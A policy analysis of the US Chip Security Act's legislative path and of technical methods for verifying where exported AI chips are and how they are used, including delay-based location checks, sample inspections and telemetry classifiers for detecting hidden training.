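Some of the remaining changes protect the industry. The amendment excludes ordinary processors and most network chips, and exempts foundries unless they also design the product. It specifies that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, "geofencing" (which would make a chip stop working outside a set area) or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, though it does not forbid Commerce from requiring them under other powers. The Secretary could also waive the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules.

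The study no longer covers ways to alter smuggled chips. The people conducting it need not consider workload verification, but they may examine any other method they think appropriate. This version therefore does not ensure that a government could learn what exported chips compute.

### From a committee vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Huizenga crediting the administration's technical assistance and feedback from industry, which probably explain much of the softening. Support had also grown since the House's China committee reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used advanced American chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes that finding as a spur to the bill.

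The committee's version already allowed several kinds of check. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. CBO expects the bill to require ten more full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total between 2026 and 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports for Congress. These tasks don't include inspecting data centres or monitoring location signals, so CBO evidently expects companies to do the checking and BIS to deal with the results.

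A bill approved by a committee can still wait a long time for a vote of the whole House, so supporters of the act turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets military policy. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported on 15 July that the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill offer together, would include the act. The amendment would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. On 14 July, Democrats had voted against starting debate on the Senate's defence bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost.

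The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026), leaving the two chambers to negotiate over the chip measures. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised after the November elections to work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill. Nvidia was then under scrutiny over its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

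Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They said the three bills had changed little. As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final text, both chambers still had to vote, and the president still had to sign. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for half a century, so the package's chances look good.

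Eastland says the measure requires "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. The "or" suggests that the House's flexible approach has survived. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that every chip leaving the United States should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". However, an operator could satisfy the June amendment without any tags by counting its servers and signing a statement.

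If the final text follows the June timetable and the president signs it in late December, Congress would receive Commerce's report next July. The proposed rule would follow in September, and the requirement would be in force by the end of 2027. Nvidia may have made the requirement easier to implement. On 30 November, it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. That makes it harder to argue that no feasible technique existed when the law passed.

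### Registers, notifications and conditions of sale

All these versions of the Chip Security Act would also allow, but not require, the Secretary of Commerce to keep a register of covered exported chips, with the location and current end user of each. The 2025 versions would have required only holders of an export authorisation to supply this information. The June 2026 amendment would extend the duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, exporting or physically guarding the chips. That would give Commerce considerably more information, because Nvidia, a server maker and a data centre's security contractor each know different things about the chips.

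The register clause has received less attention than the location clause, and its drafters seem to have been unsure what they wanted. The August 2025 draft still contains the bracketed note "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" A useful register would need an entry for each serial number and a new entry whenever the chip changed owner or site. An investigator who found a server in Shenzhen could then look up its last declared owner, which the monthly reports to BIS do not allow.

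Smugglers have copied serial numbers onto other machines to deceive inspectors. A register would not expose this if the copies in Malaysia matched their entries and no one reported the originals in China. It would help more when chips are missing. With a register, Megaspeed would have had to either account for the roughly 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia could not find or give BIS a false statement, which prosecutors can often prove more easily than a smuggling route.

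The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and CNAS have proposed a requirement to report chips' location and ownership, which can change after the sale. Notification is inexpensive and needs no new technology. It works well against carelessness, such as when a bankrupt data centre's creditors sell its servers without checking the buyers. Deliberate smugglers would file nothing or lie, so the requirement would do little to stop them unless inspectors or technical checks could catch them.

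Another design, conditional export controls, makes continued access to chips depend on regular compliance reports. If a buyer stopped reporting, BIS could block its next shipment. That threat should be a strong incentive for a large cloud company that buys new chips every year, but it gives no incentive to a shell company that plans to disappear after one order. These conditions therefore work best alongside strict checks on first-time buyers.

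The Chip Security Act contains a mild form of the same bargain. The Senate bill would have the Commerce Department recommend looser export rules for chips with good security mechanisms, and the July 2025 draft suggests faster licensing for them. Both would give exporters a commercial reason to accept more monitoring than the law requires, without punishing buyers who fail to report.

In March 2026, news reports described a draft rule that sorted exports into tiers by size, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 chips. Tiers let officials concentrate on the largest purchases. Chip counts are a crude measure of size, though, because 1,000 Nvidia B300s have more than three times the TPP of 1,000 H100s (54 million against 15.8 million). A buyer could also split an order among several companies, as the smugglers in the CNAS simulation did, unless BIS added up purchases by companies under common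 control. The November rule uses total TPP for its remote-access threshold, which accounts for differences in chip performance.

In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information and protect them from dismissal. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have 120 days to open a secure channel for tips and would have to investigate credible ones within 60 days. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed to pass the House.

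Whistleblowers can report what other systems miss, though they cannot supply regular data. A warehouse worker may know that someone has changed the labels on a pallet of servers, and an engineer may know who really uses a cluster. Adding rewards for whistleblowers to any of the other proposals would cost little.

The table compares what BIS would learn under each proposal. It omits the draft tiers because a size threshold determines which exports get closer attention but does not itself produce information about a chip after delivery.

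| Proposal | Location | Use | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | Location checks; exporters report known moves | Exporters report a change of user; study of workload checks | Exporters report tampering; study of countermeasures |
| House amendment, June 2026 | Checks that chips are not in listed countries; reports optional | No workload checks | Reports of tampering optional; study of countermeasures |
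| Register under the act (optional) | Recorded for each product | Name of the current end user | Details of the security mechanism (2026 version) |
| Notification of location and ownership | Declared by the party that must notify | None | None |
| Conditional export controls | As the conditions require | As the conditions require | As the conditions require |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Tips about diversion | Tips about illegal users | Tips, if they concern an export violation |

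## Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act doesn't specify how a company should show where a chip is. Researchers who support location checks mostly favour delay-based verification, which times a chip's reply to a signal to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares several methods and judges this one the most promising. Network researchers have used round-trip times to locate ordinary computers for more than 20 years, but *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the technique as potentially very slow when there are many machines to find.

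### Timing a signed reply

The check needs a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, and a chip that can prove its identity. It has five steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer fixed in its hardware.
3. The chip returns the signature, and the landmark stops the clock.
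4. The landmark confirms that the signature came from the right chip.
5. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, roughly two thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal travels there and back, so the time is halved:

maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2 = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur challenges a chip that should be in Johor and receives a valid reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of the landmark. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,870 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not in China. It could still be anywhere in peninsular Malaysia, or in Singapore, southernmost Thailand or much of Sumatra.

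The number in each challenge has to be random because an owner could otherwise record replies and play them back. The signature stops another computer in Johor from posing as the chip. A smuggler could put a relay in Johor that forwards each challenge to the real chip in Shenzhen, but the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds because Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur.

A cautious regulator might not assume that the signal travels through fibre, since radio and laser signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses that higher speed in its formula. At that speed, a 6-millisecond reply puts the chip within 900 km. To rule out Hainan, a reply must arrive in less than about 12.5 milliseconds, compared with 18.7 for fibre, so the 6-millisecond reply in the example rules it out at either speed.

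More landmarks narrow the area. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from the same chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of Singapore and within 600 km of Kuala Lumpur. That excludes Thailand and the north of Sumatra, but not Singapore.

Replies take longer than the formula's ideal time because cables take detours and routers delay traffic. One remedy is to measure repeatedly and keep the fastest time, which is least affected by congestion. An unsigned plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* like the IAPS report, draws on interviews with seven network and security researchers and suggests that each landmark take about 20 measurements.

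The time the chip takes to sign also raises the limit on how far away it could be. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the limit grows by 500 km. Engineers could avoid most of this delay by having the chip sign once, to open an encrypted connection, and then timing quick exchanges inside it. But most GPUs cannot use a network on their own, so the server's ordinary processor handles the connection. The timing would then show the processor's location, and the GPU might be elsewhere. Under the unsigned plan, the processor would therefore only pass on messages that the GPU has signed. According to the plan, newer products that combine the two in one unit reduce the problem.

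### What a reply proves

A valid reply proves that the chip holding the key was within a certain distance of the landmark when it replied. It does not identify the building, the owner or the user. It also does not show where the chip is the next day, so the landmark has to repeat the check.

A slow reply also does not show that a chip has been smuggled. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds puts the chip within 4,000 km of Kuala Lumpur, an area that includes both Johor and Shenzhen, but a congested network could have caused the delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) formally states that a dishonest operator can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive faster than physics allows. At 200 milliseconds the limit is 20,000 km, halfway around the world, so the chip could be anywhere. AI Frontiers notes that a regulator could treat a range that wide as a sign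 of tampering.

Location checks that rely on a chip's signing key assume that the key is still inside the chip. If someone extracted it, a computer in Johor could sign for a GPU in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising a GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, this method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs.

### Tests and accuracy

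In 2025 a small team of data centre security specialists showed that the method works on Nvidia's H100. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), generalist software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software. Transformer reports that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing power on demand, so the team did not have to install servers. Neither account gives the prototype's accuracy or how long the chip took to sign. The demonstration is good evidence that chips already in use can take part, but weak evidence of how precisely the method could locate them.

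Most accuracy figures come from experiments on ordinary networked computers. The unsigned plan cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that used 80 landmarks to locate machines in Europe to within about 100 km, and a 2024 study by Sheng and colleagues that used 450 to achieve similar precision in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km).

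*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports one of the few location tests on GPUs. Customers renting these GPUs have no access to a signing key, so the method identifies each GPU by a physical fingerprint and combines that with round-trip times. It located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, and a V100, an older Nvidia model whose nearest reliable landmark was further away, to within 298 km.

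An error of 100 km matters in Taiwan, though hardly in Kuala Lumpur. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark beside a data centre on the coast there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the mainland, and the chip could take longer than that just to sign the reply. The unsigned plan recommends especially dense landmarks there and near the border between the Koreas, and suggests satellite positioning as a supplement. Johor and Singapore are so close together that a delay check would probably miss an unlicensed move from one to the other. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

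Many of the sharper estimates use a curve showing how far a signal usually travels in a given time, rather than using the speed of light directly. Landmarks produce the data for this curve by timing signals to one another over known distances. In the method the unsigned plan favours, about 95% of the measurements fall within the curve. This gives a smaller area than the speed-of-light limit, but it creates a way to cheat.

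Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a smuggler could use "dark fibre", private cable that carries no other traffic, to make a chip seem closer than it is. Suppose ordinary replies in the region take twice the theoretical minimum time. A curve fitted to them would convert a 25-millisecond reply to a distance of 1,250 km, well short of China, but over a direct private cable that reply could come from Shenzhen. The physical limit for a 25-millisecond reply is 2,500 km, which does not rule out Shenzhen. A regulator should therefore use the physical limit to decide whether to clear a chip, and the fitted curve only to guess where it might be.

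An opponent who took over a landmark could also falsify its measurements. The method by Sheng and colleagues tolerates a certain share of dishonest landmarks, which is a reason to use more landmarks than the minimum needed to calculate a chip's location.

Checking location with landmarks is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer reports a matching IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. (The IAPS report's summary gives less than $1 million to set up the scheme and run it for several years, which can't include a network of that size.) Spread over 100,000 GPUs, even $12.5 million a year comes to $125 per GPU.

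### How Nvidia estimates location

In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this kind of tracking was two to four years away. By that December, Nvidia was privately demonstrating a version that is part of its Fleet Intelligence software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The feature was to appear first on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, while Nvidia looked for ways to support older chips such as the H100.

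PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares the precision of Nvidia's tracking to that of looking up an internet address, which usually gives the right country but often the wrong city. That would be enough to notice that a server meant for Malaysia was in China, but the comparison is not a measured margin of error.

It also matters who measures the network delay. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese news report that relays The Register, software on the server collects the delay along with readings such as power draw and temperature. The GPU signs the bundle with its built-in certificate, and Nvidia's servers check it. If so, the clock runs on a machine that the operator controls, and an operator who could tamper with the software might supply a false delay before the GPU signs it. A landmark that keeps its own time avoids this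 weakness.

The location on the operator's screen is a label that the operator chose. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a new machine appears as "Unassigned" until the operator puts it in a "Compute Zone", such as a data centre or a country. An auditor who sees "Malaysia" there should therefore ask for the delay measurements as well.

Signed reports also work only on Blackwell GPUs and their successors, Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. That excludes the H100 and H200, many of which were abroad before Nvidia released Blackwell or Vera Rubin. The 2025 prototype suggests, however, that the H100's hardware could support signed reports.

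### Satellites, internet addresses and shipping records

Satellite positioning is an alternative, but the signals are weak and often do not reach the inside of a data centre, and a cheap transmitter can imitate them. The European Union's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages, which makes forgery harder. The operator would still need to install an antenna with a view of the sky, and the reading would give the antenna's position. The GPU could be elsewhere, connected by a cable or network link, so a regulator would also need to time the connection between the antenna and the GPU.

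Websites guess a visitor's country by looking up their internet address in a database. The same lookup costs almost nothing to run on a chip and needs no cooperation from it, but it is the easiest check to defeat, because a virtual private network (VPN) can show an address in another country. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) calls address lookup unsuitable for authentication for this reason. A VPN does not help against a delay check, because routing through it makes the reply slower.

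Address lookups and delay checks can't follow a chip in a crate, because it has no power or network connection. Smugglers often divert chips at this stage, before anyone has installed them. Chipmakers used to send employees to follow a production run to its destination and account for every sealed crate, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes. Today an exporter can put a battery-powered tracker in a pallet, or compare the carrier's tracking data with the bill of lading and the warehouse's receiving log, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. But the tracker shows where the pallet is, not the chips, and a smuggler who finds it can leave it in the warehouse. Shipping documents can also be false. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness and expect them to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

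| Method | What it locates | When it works | Simplest way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | The chip that holds the signing key | While the chip is running and online | Disconnect the chip |
| Satellite positioning | An antenna | While the antenna can see the sky | Imitate the signal or move the antenna |
| Internet address lookup | A network connection | While the chip is online | Use a VPN |
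| Shipment tracker | A crate or pallet | In transit, until the battery dies | Remove the tracker |
| Physical inspection | The chips an inspector examines | On the day of the visit | Show fake servers with copied labels |

### Inspecting a random sample

An inspector does not have to examine every chip. If a share *m* of a site's chips is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* of them at random, the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is:

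1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

Each request has a chance of 1 − *m* of falling on a chip that is still there, and the inspector misses the problem only if all *n* requests do. For a 95% chance of discovery the inspector needs the following samples:

| Share of chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An inspector needs about 299 checks to detect a 1% loss, whether the site should hold 10,000 chips or 100,000. Larger losses take far fewer checks to find. At Megaspeed, where Nvidia could not find about 37% of the imported GPUs, ten random requests would have had a 99% chance of revealing the gap. A patient smuggler can make detection harder by keeping losses small.

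The arithmetic works only if the inspector draws from a list of the serial numbers that should be at the site. An inspector who picks chips from the racks will never pick a missing one. The monthly reports to BIS would not supply that list, so inspectors would have to get it from the seller or a register. Smugglers also tend to take whole servers, so the eight GPUs in one server are usually all present or all gone, and the inspector should draw servers instead of chips.

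Fake servers make each check less likely to reveal missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men associated with Supermicro sent servers to China and put non-working copies in their place, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If a fake deceives an inspector half the time, the inspector needs about twice as many checks to find a 10% loss, 59 instead of 29. Having a running chip sign a challenge in front of the inspector would be much harder to fake than a sticker.

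Avellar and Grunewald also consider ways to check chips without sending anyone. An auditor can watch a live video and tell the staff which rack to open. AI-generated video could imitate a compliant data centre, so the auditor should ask staff to do things they can't prepare for, such as holding up a code. Another option is to demand that the owner send selected chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, though a courier could fly a few chips from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in that time.

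They argue that such returns would add little to the normal work of a data centre, where staff already replace failed GPUs. One study of 1,056 GPUs found that about 0.45% needed replacement each year, or about 45 a year at a site with 10,000 GPUs. The claim does not hold for a programme that aims to detect a 1% loss, which would take 299 returns. It does hold for one that looks for losses of 10% or more, which needs 29.

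Visits and returns cost far more per chip than an exchange of signals. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has promised to continue its own checks at customers' sites. BIS, however, has few officers abroad. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay checks continuously and using video or visits when something looks wrong.

### When a chip does not reply

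The usual sign of a problem is that a chip has stopped replying. The new owner of a smuggled chip will disconnect it from the landmarks, and can still train models on it offline.

Many chips that haven't been smuggled also fail to reply to landmarks, so a missing reply doesn't show that a chip was smuggled. The chip may be in a warehouse, under repair, switched off to save power, or behind a firewall, which normally blocks landmarks' signals unless the operator lets them through. Some operators also keep sensitive machines off the internet altogether.

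Delay checks still help, because inspectors can skip the chips that pass. Suppose that a site in Johor should hold 10,000 GPUs and that smugglers have taken 100. An inspector choosing at random from the full list needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding a missing one. If 9,700 GPUs reply quickly enough to show they are not in China, the 100 missing ones are among the other 300, and eight random checks are enough. An operator could hide the loss better by leaving more GPUs disconnected. With 3,000 not replying, the inspector would need 89 checks, but the operator would have to explain why almost a third of an expensive data centre is offline.

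A regulator also has to decide how long a chip may go without replying. A one-day limit would produce constant false alarms, while a three-month limit would give a smuggler time to deliver the chip and be paid before anyone checked. The unsigned plan would have owners report resales and retirements, so that officials know which gaps to expect, and would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. It also raises the possibility of chips that slow down or stop after failed checks. A smuggler who disconnected such a chip would lose some or all of its computing power, but a faulty landmark could also shut down a lawful data centre. The plan would therefore delay this feature until the system has proved accurate and secure.

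The hardest chips to locate are those that have never replied to a location check. A chip that smugglers divert on its way from the factory leaves no last known position and no sudden gap in a record. Officials can notice its absence only if they know that the chip exists, who bought it and when it should have come online. A rule could, for example, give the buyer 60 days from delivery to connect each chip, identified by its serial number, to a landmark or show it to an inspector.

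## Measuring how a chip is used

A quick reply to a landmark shows roughly where a chip is, but not whether it is idle or training a large model around the clock. Measuring use requires telemetry, the measurements a machine sends out about itself. Data centres already collect plenty of it because idle or overheating GPUs cost their owners money. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence, the software with the location feature, free to owners and operators of its data centre GPUs, largely to help them find faults and underused machines. Regulators could use the same readings, although the best-known one is a poor guide to how hard a chip is working.

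### What the counters record

Most of the readings come from counters in the chip's hardware. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a program that runs on the server, reads them once a second by default and up to ten times a second on request, according to Nvidia's *Profiling*, a page of the program's documentation. Fleet Intelligence gets much of its data through DCGM, and Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists every item. The ones that bear on use are:

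- the power the GPU draws, in watts, and the energy it has consumed;
- the activity of its streaming multiprocessors, the hundred or so processing units that share out the GPU's work;
- the activity of its tensor cores, circuits inside those units that multiply tables of numbers and so do most of the arithmetic in AI;
- memory activity, the share of time in which data moves to or from the GPU's own memory;
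- traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and over PCIe, the slower connection to the rest of the server.

Heavy NVLink traffic suggests that several GPUs are working on one job. Measuring it helps determine how many chips a customer is using together, which the monthly reports to BIS do not show.

The energy total covers only the time since someone last reloaded the driver, the software through which the server controls the GPU, so an inspector would need a continuous record to get a yearly total. Readings also go blank when engineers pause DCGM to run another Nvidia diagnostic tool, so a gap is not in itself evidence of concealment. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that operators can get most of the finer readings on the H100 and later chips without DCGM, through Nvidia's basic management library.

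### Why 100% utilisation can mean an almost idle chip

Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines the number that monitoring software usually labels "GPU utilisation" as the percentage of a sample period in which at least one kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, was running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. GPU utilisation doesn't measure how much of the chip the kernel occupies. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has 108 streaming multiprocessors, and a kernel that keeps only one of them busy produces a GPU utilisation of 100%.

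DCGM's figure for multiprocessor activity averages over all the units, so it gives a very different result:

| What runs on an A100 during the interval | GPU utilisation | Multiprocessor activity |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel on 1 of the 108 units, throughout | 100% | 0.9% |
| A kernel on a fifth of the units, throughout | 100% | 20% |
| A kernel on all the units, for a fifth of the time | 20% | 20% |
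| A kernel on all the units, throughout | 100% | 100% |

Multiprocessor activity can mislead too, because DCGM counts a unit as active while its work is only waiting for data from memory. Tensor-core activity comes closer to measuring arithmetic. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, says in its documentation page *Measuring MFU and job performance* that high GPU utilisation with low tensor-core activity is normal for some workloads, such as those limited by memory or communication. Trainy, which sells software for GPU clusters, describes a training job that showed 100% GPU utilisation but reached only about 20% of the chips' peak computing speed.

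Power draw is a useful cross-check on utilisation figures. A GPU at "100%" utilisation draws much less power when it is only moving data than when it is multiplying matrices, according to the Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data centre operators.

A rule that asked operators to report utilisation would therefore collect numbers that nobody could compare. It would also be easy to cheat, since a front company holding chips for resale could run a trivial kernel on each and report high utilisation. Fleet Intelligence collects both this coarse figure, which Nvidia's documentation calls the "canonical" one for planning capacity, and the finer ones. A regulator should ask for tensor-core activity and power.

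### From utilisation to total computation

Laws about AI models usually count operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's article, explains. A regulator can convert chips and time into operations with one multiplication:

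operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of peak achieved

Engineers call the last term model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers AI models use. To calculate MFU, CoreWeave multiplies the operations the model needs for one training step by the steps completed per second, then divides by the combined peak speed of the GPUs. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained its Llama 3.1 models, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Trainy gives 35–45% as typical for language models, so 40% is a reasonable assumption when no better figure is available.

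Take 750 H100s, roughly the size at which the November rule's 12 million TPP threshold applies, and run them for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

750 × 989 × 10¹² × 2,592,000 × 0.4 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³

That is about 8 × 10²³ operations a month, so the chips would need roughly 13 months to reach 10²⁵. The estimate depends heavily on the share of peak, and at 20% they would need 26 months. It also depends on the number format, because an H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here. A developer who trained in 8 bits at the same share of peak would need six and a half months.

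A count of operations also reflects how long a customer has the chips, which the November rule's threshold ignores. A tenant with 700 H100s is under that threshold, but in a year at 40% of peak it would perform 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly enough to trigger the EU's presumption.

A regulator would rarely know the true share of peak, because calculating it requires details of the model. Tensor-core activity gives an upper limit, since training that relies on the tensor cores can't reach a higher share of peak than the fraction of time they are active. If the 750 H100s averaged 55%, they performed at most about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in the month. The rental bill alone gives a looser limit. Running at full speed for 30 days, 750 H100s would perform 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, too few to train a model that requires 10²⁵.

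Another way to estimate training computation is to multiply 6 by the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By that formula, a month on the 750 H100s is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 1.8 trillion tokens. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) compared 23 pairs of hardware-based and model-based estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The JRC suggests that developers report both, because a wide gap could reveal undercounting.

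The total from telemetry differs from the computation used to develop any one model. The chips may have spent part of the month running models for customers or running experiments that were later discarded, which the JRC recommends leaving out of a model's count. So an operator whose chips perform 10²⁵ operations in a year may not have trained any model near the EU's threshold.

Small but important jobs can also be hard to detect in the total. The JRC gives the example of further training that steers a model with 405 billion parameters towards more useful answers. This takes about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training, and would take the 750 H100s less than half an hour at 40% of peak.

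### Telling training from other work

Training a model and serving it to users (called inference) leave different traces. Workload classification is the attempt to tell from these traces whether a chip is doing training, inference or something else, such as simulating the weather or mining cryptocurrency.

In training, the chip runs a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), calculates how each parameter should change (the backward pass), and changes them all (the update). On a large cluster, the GPUs also pause to exchange results, and their power draw falls while they do. The cycle repeats about once a second for weeks. Inference needs only the forward pass, and users' requests arrive irregularly, so it lacks this steady cycle. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as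 running only the forward pass on it.

Operators used telemetry to sort jobs before anyone wanted to use it to police them. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025), for instance, describes how to tell whether arithmetic or memory traffic limits each job, so that users can request suitable hardware.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early public test, released records of 3,430 jobs from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and invited others to identify the neural network in each. The records covered 26 kinds of network and gave seven readings for each GPU, including power, temperature and utilisation, in 60-second samples. The best method was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. It was right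 93% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 82% in the first minute of a job, possibly because all networks start by loading data in much the same way.

The experiment showed that telemetry can identify a network. However, every job in the MIT set was a training job, so the experiment did not test whether telemetry can distinguish training from inference.

Research published in 2026 has studied that question using three kinds of sensor. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings a second from the chip's own counters in 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. They gave these readings to a random forest. About 62% of the runs were training, including many that the researchers had disguised.

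In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and 680 more of disguised training. Discarding all but one reading in 256 barely changed the results, so a much slower and presumably cheaper sensor might be enough.

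Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be enough to detect AI training. A training run's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm that drifts, because every step waits for the slowest GPU, so a search for one fixed frequency misses it. Their method tracks the drifting rhythm with a technique used in sonar and in the search for gravitational waves. They had no measurements from a real site and tested the method on simulated ones.

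| Sensor | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own counters | 98.2% of samples classified correctly; 97.6% for kinds of work the classifier had not met | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for the hardest |
| Probe on one GPU's power cable | 97% classified correctly, on language models the classifier had not met | At least 99% detected for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for a fourth |
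| Meter on a whole site (simulated) | At least 96% of runs detected within five minutes, with 1% false alarms | At least 27% detected in five minutes against the strongest disguise, and 87% over a day |

The classifiers are very accurate on undisguised work, with little loss of accuracy on unfamiliar hardware. Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, where it was right more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often did worse than random guessing on data centre chips, but a regulator would have no reason to train one that way.

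Classifiers are weakest against disguises they have not been trained on. One trained only on undisguised work recognised between 0% and 100% of disguised runs, depending on the method of disguise. Once trained on examples of a particular disguise, it caught every run that used it. Rahman and Tajdari repeated this cycle of disguise and retraining for five rounds. In the last round the evader could examine the previous classifier, and some of its methods escaped detection up to 94% of the time until the researchers retrained the classifier. As with antivirus software, a regulator would have to keep the current classifier secret and keep adding new examples. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during the update, but they designed that rule after seeing the disguise.

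Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. The strongest one against the site meter didn't slow the chips, but in small-scale tests the operator needed 93% to 267% more computation to train a model to the same standard. That would be a serious burden for a company that already struggles to get enough chips.

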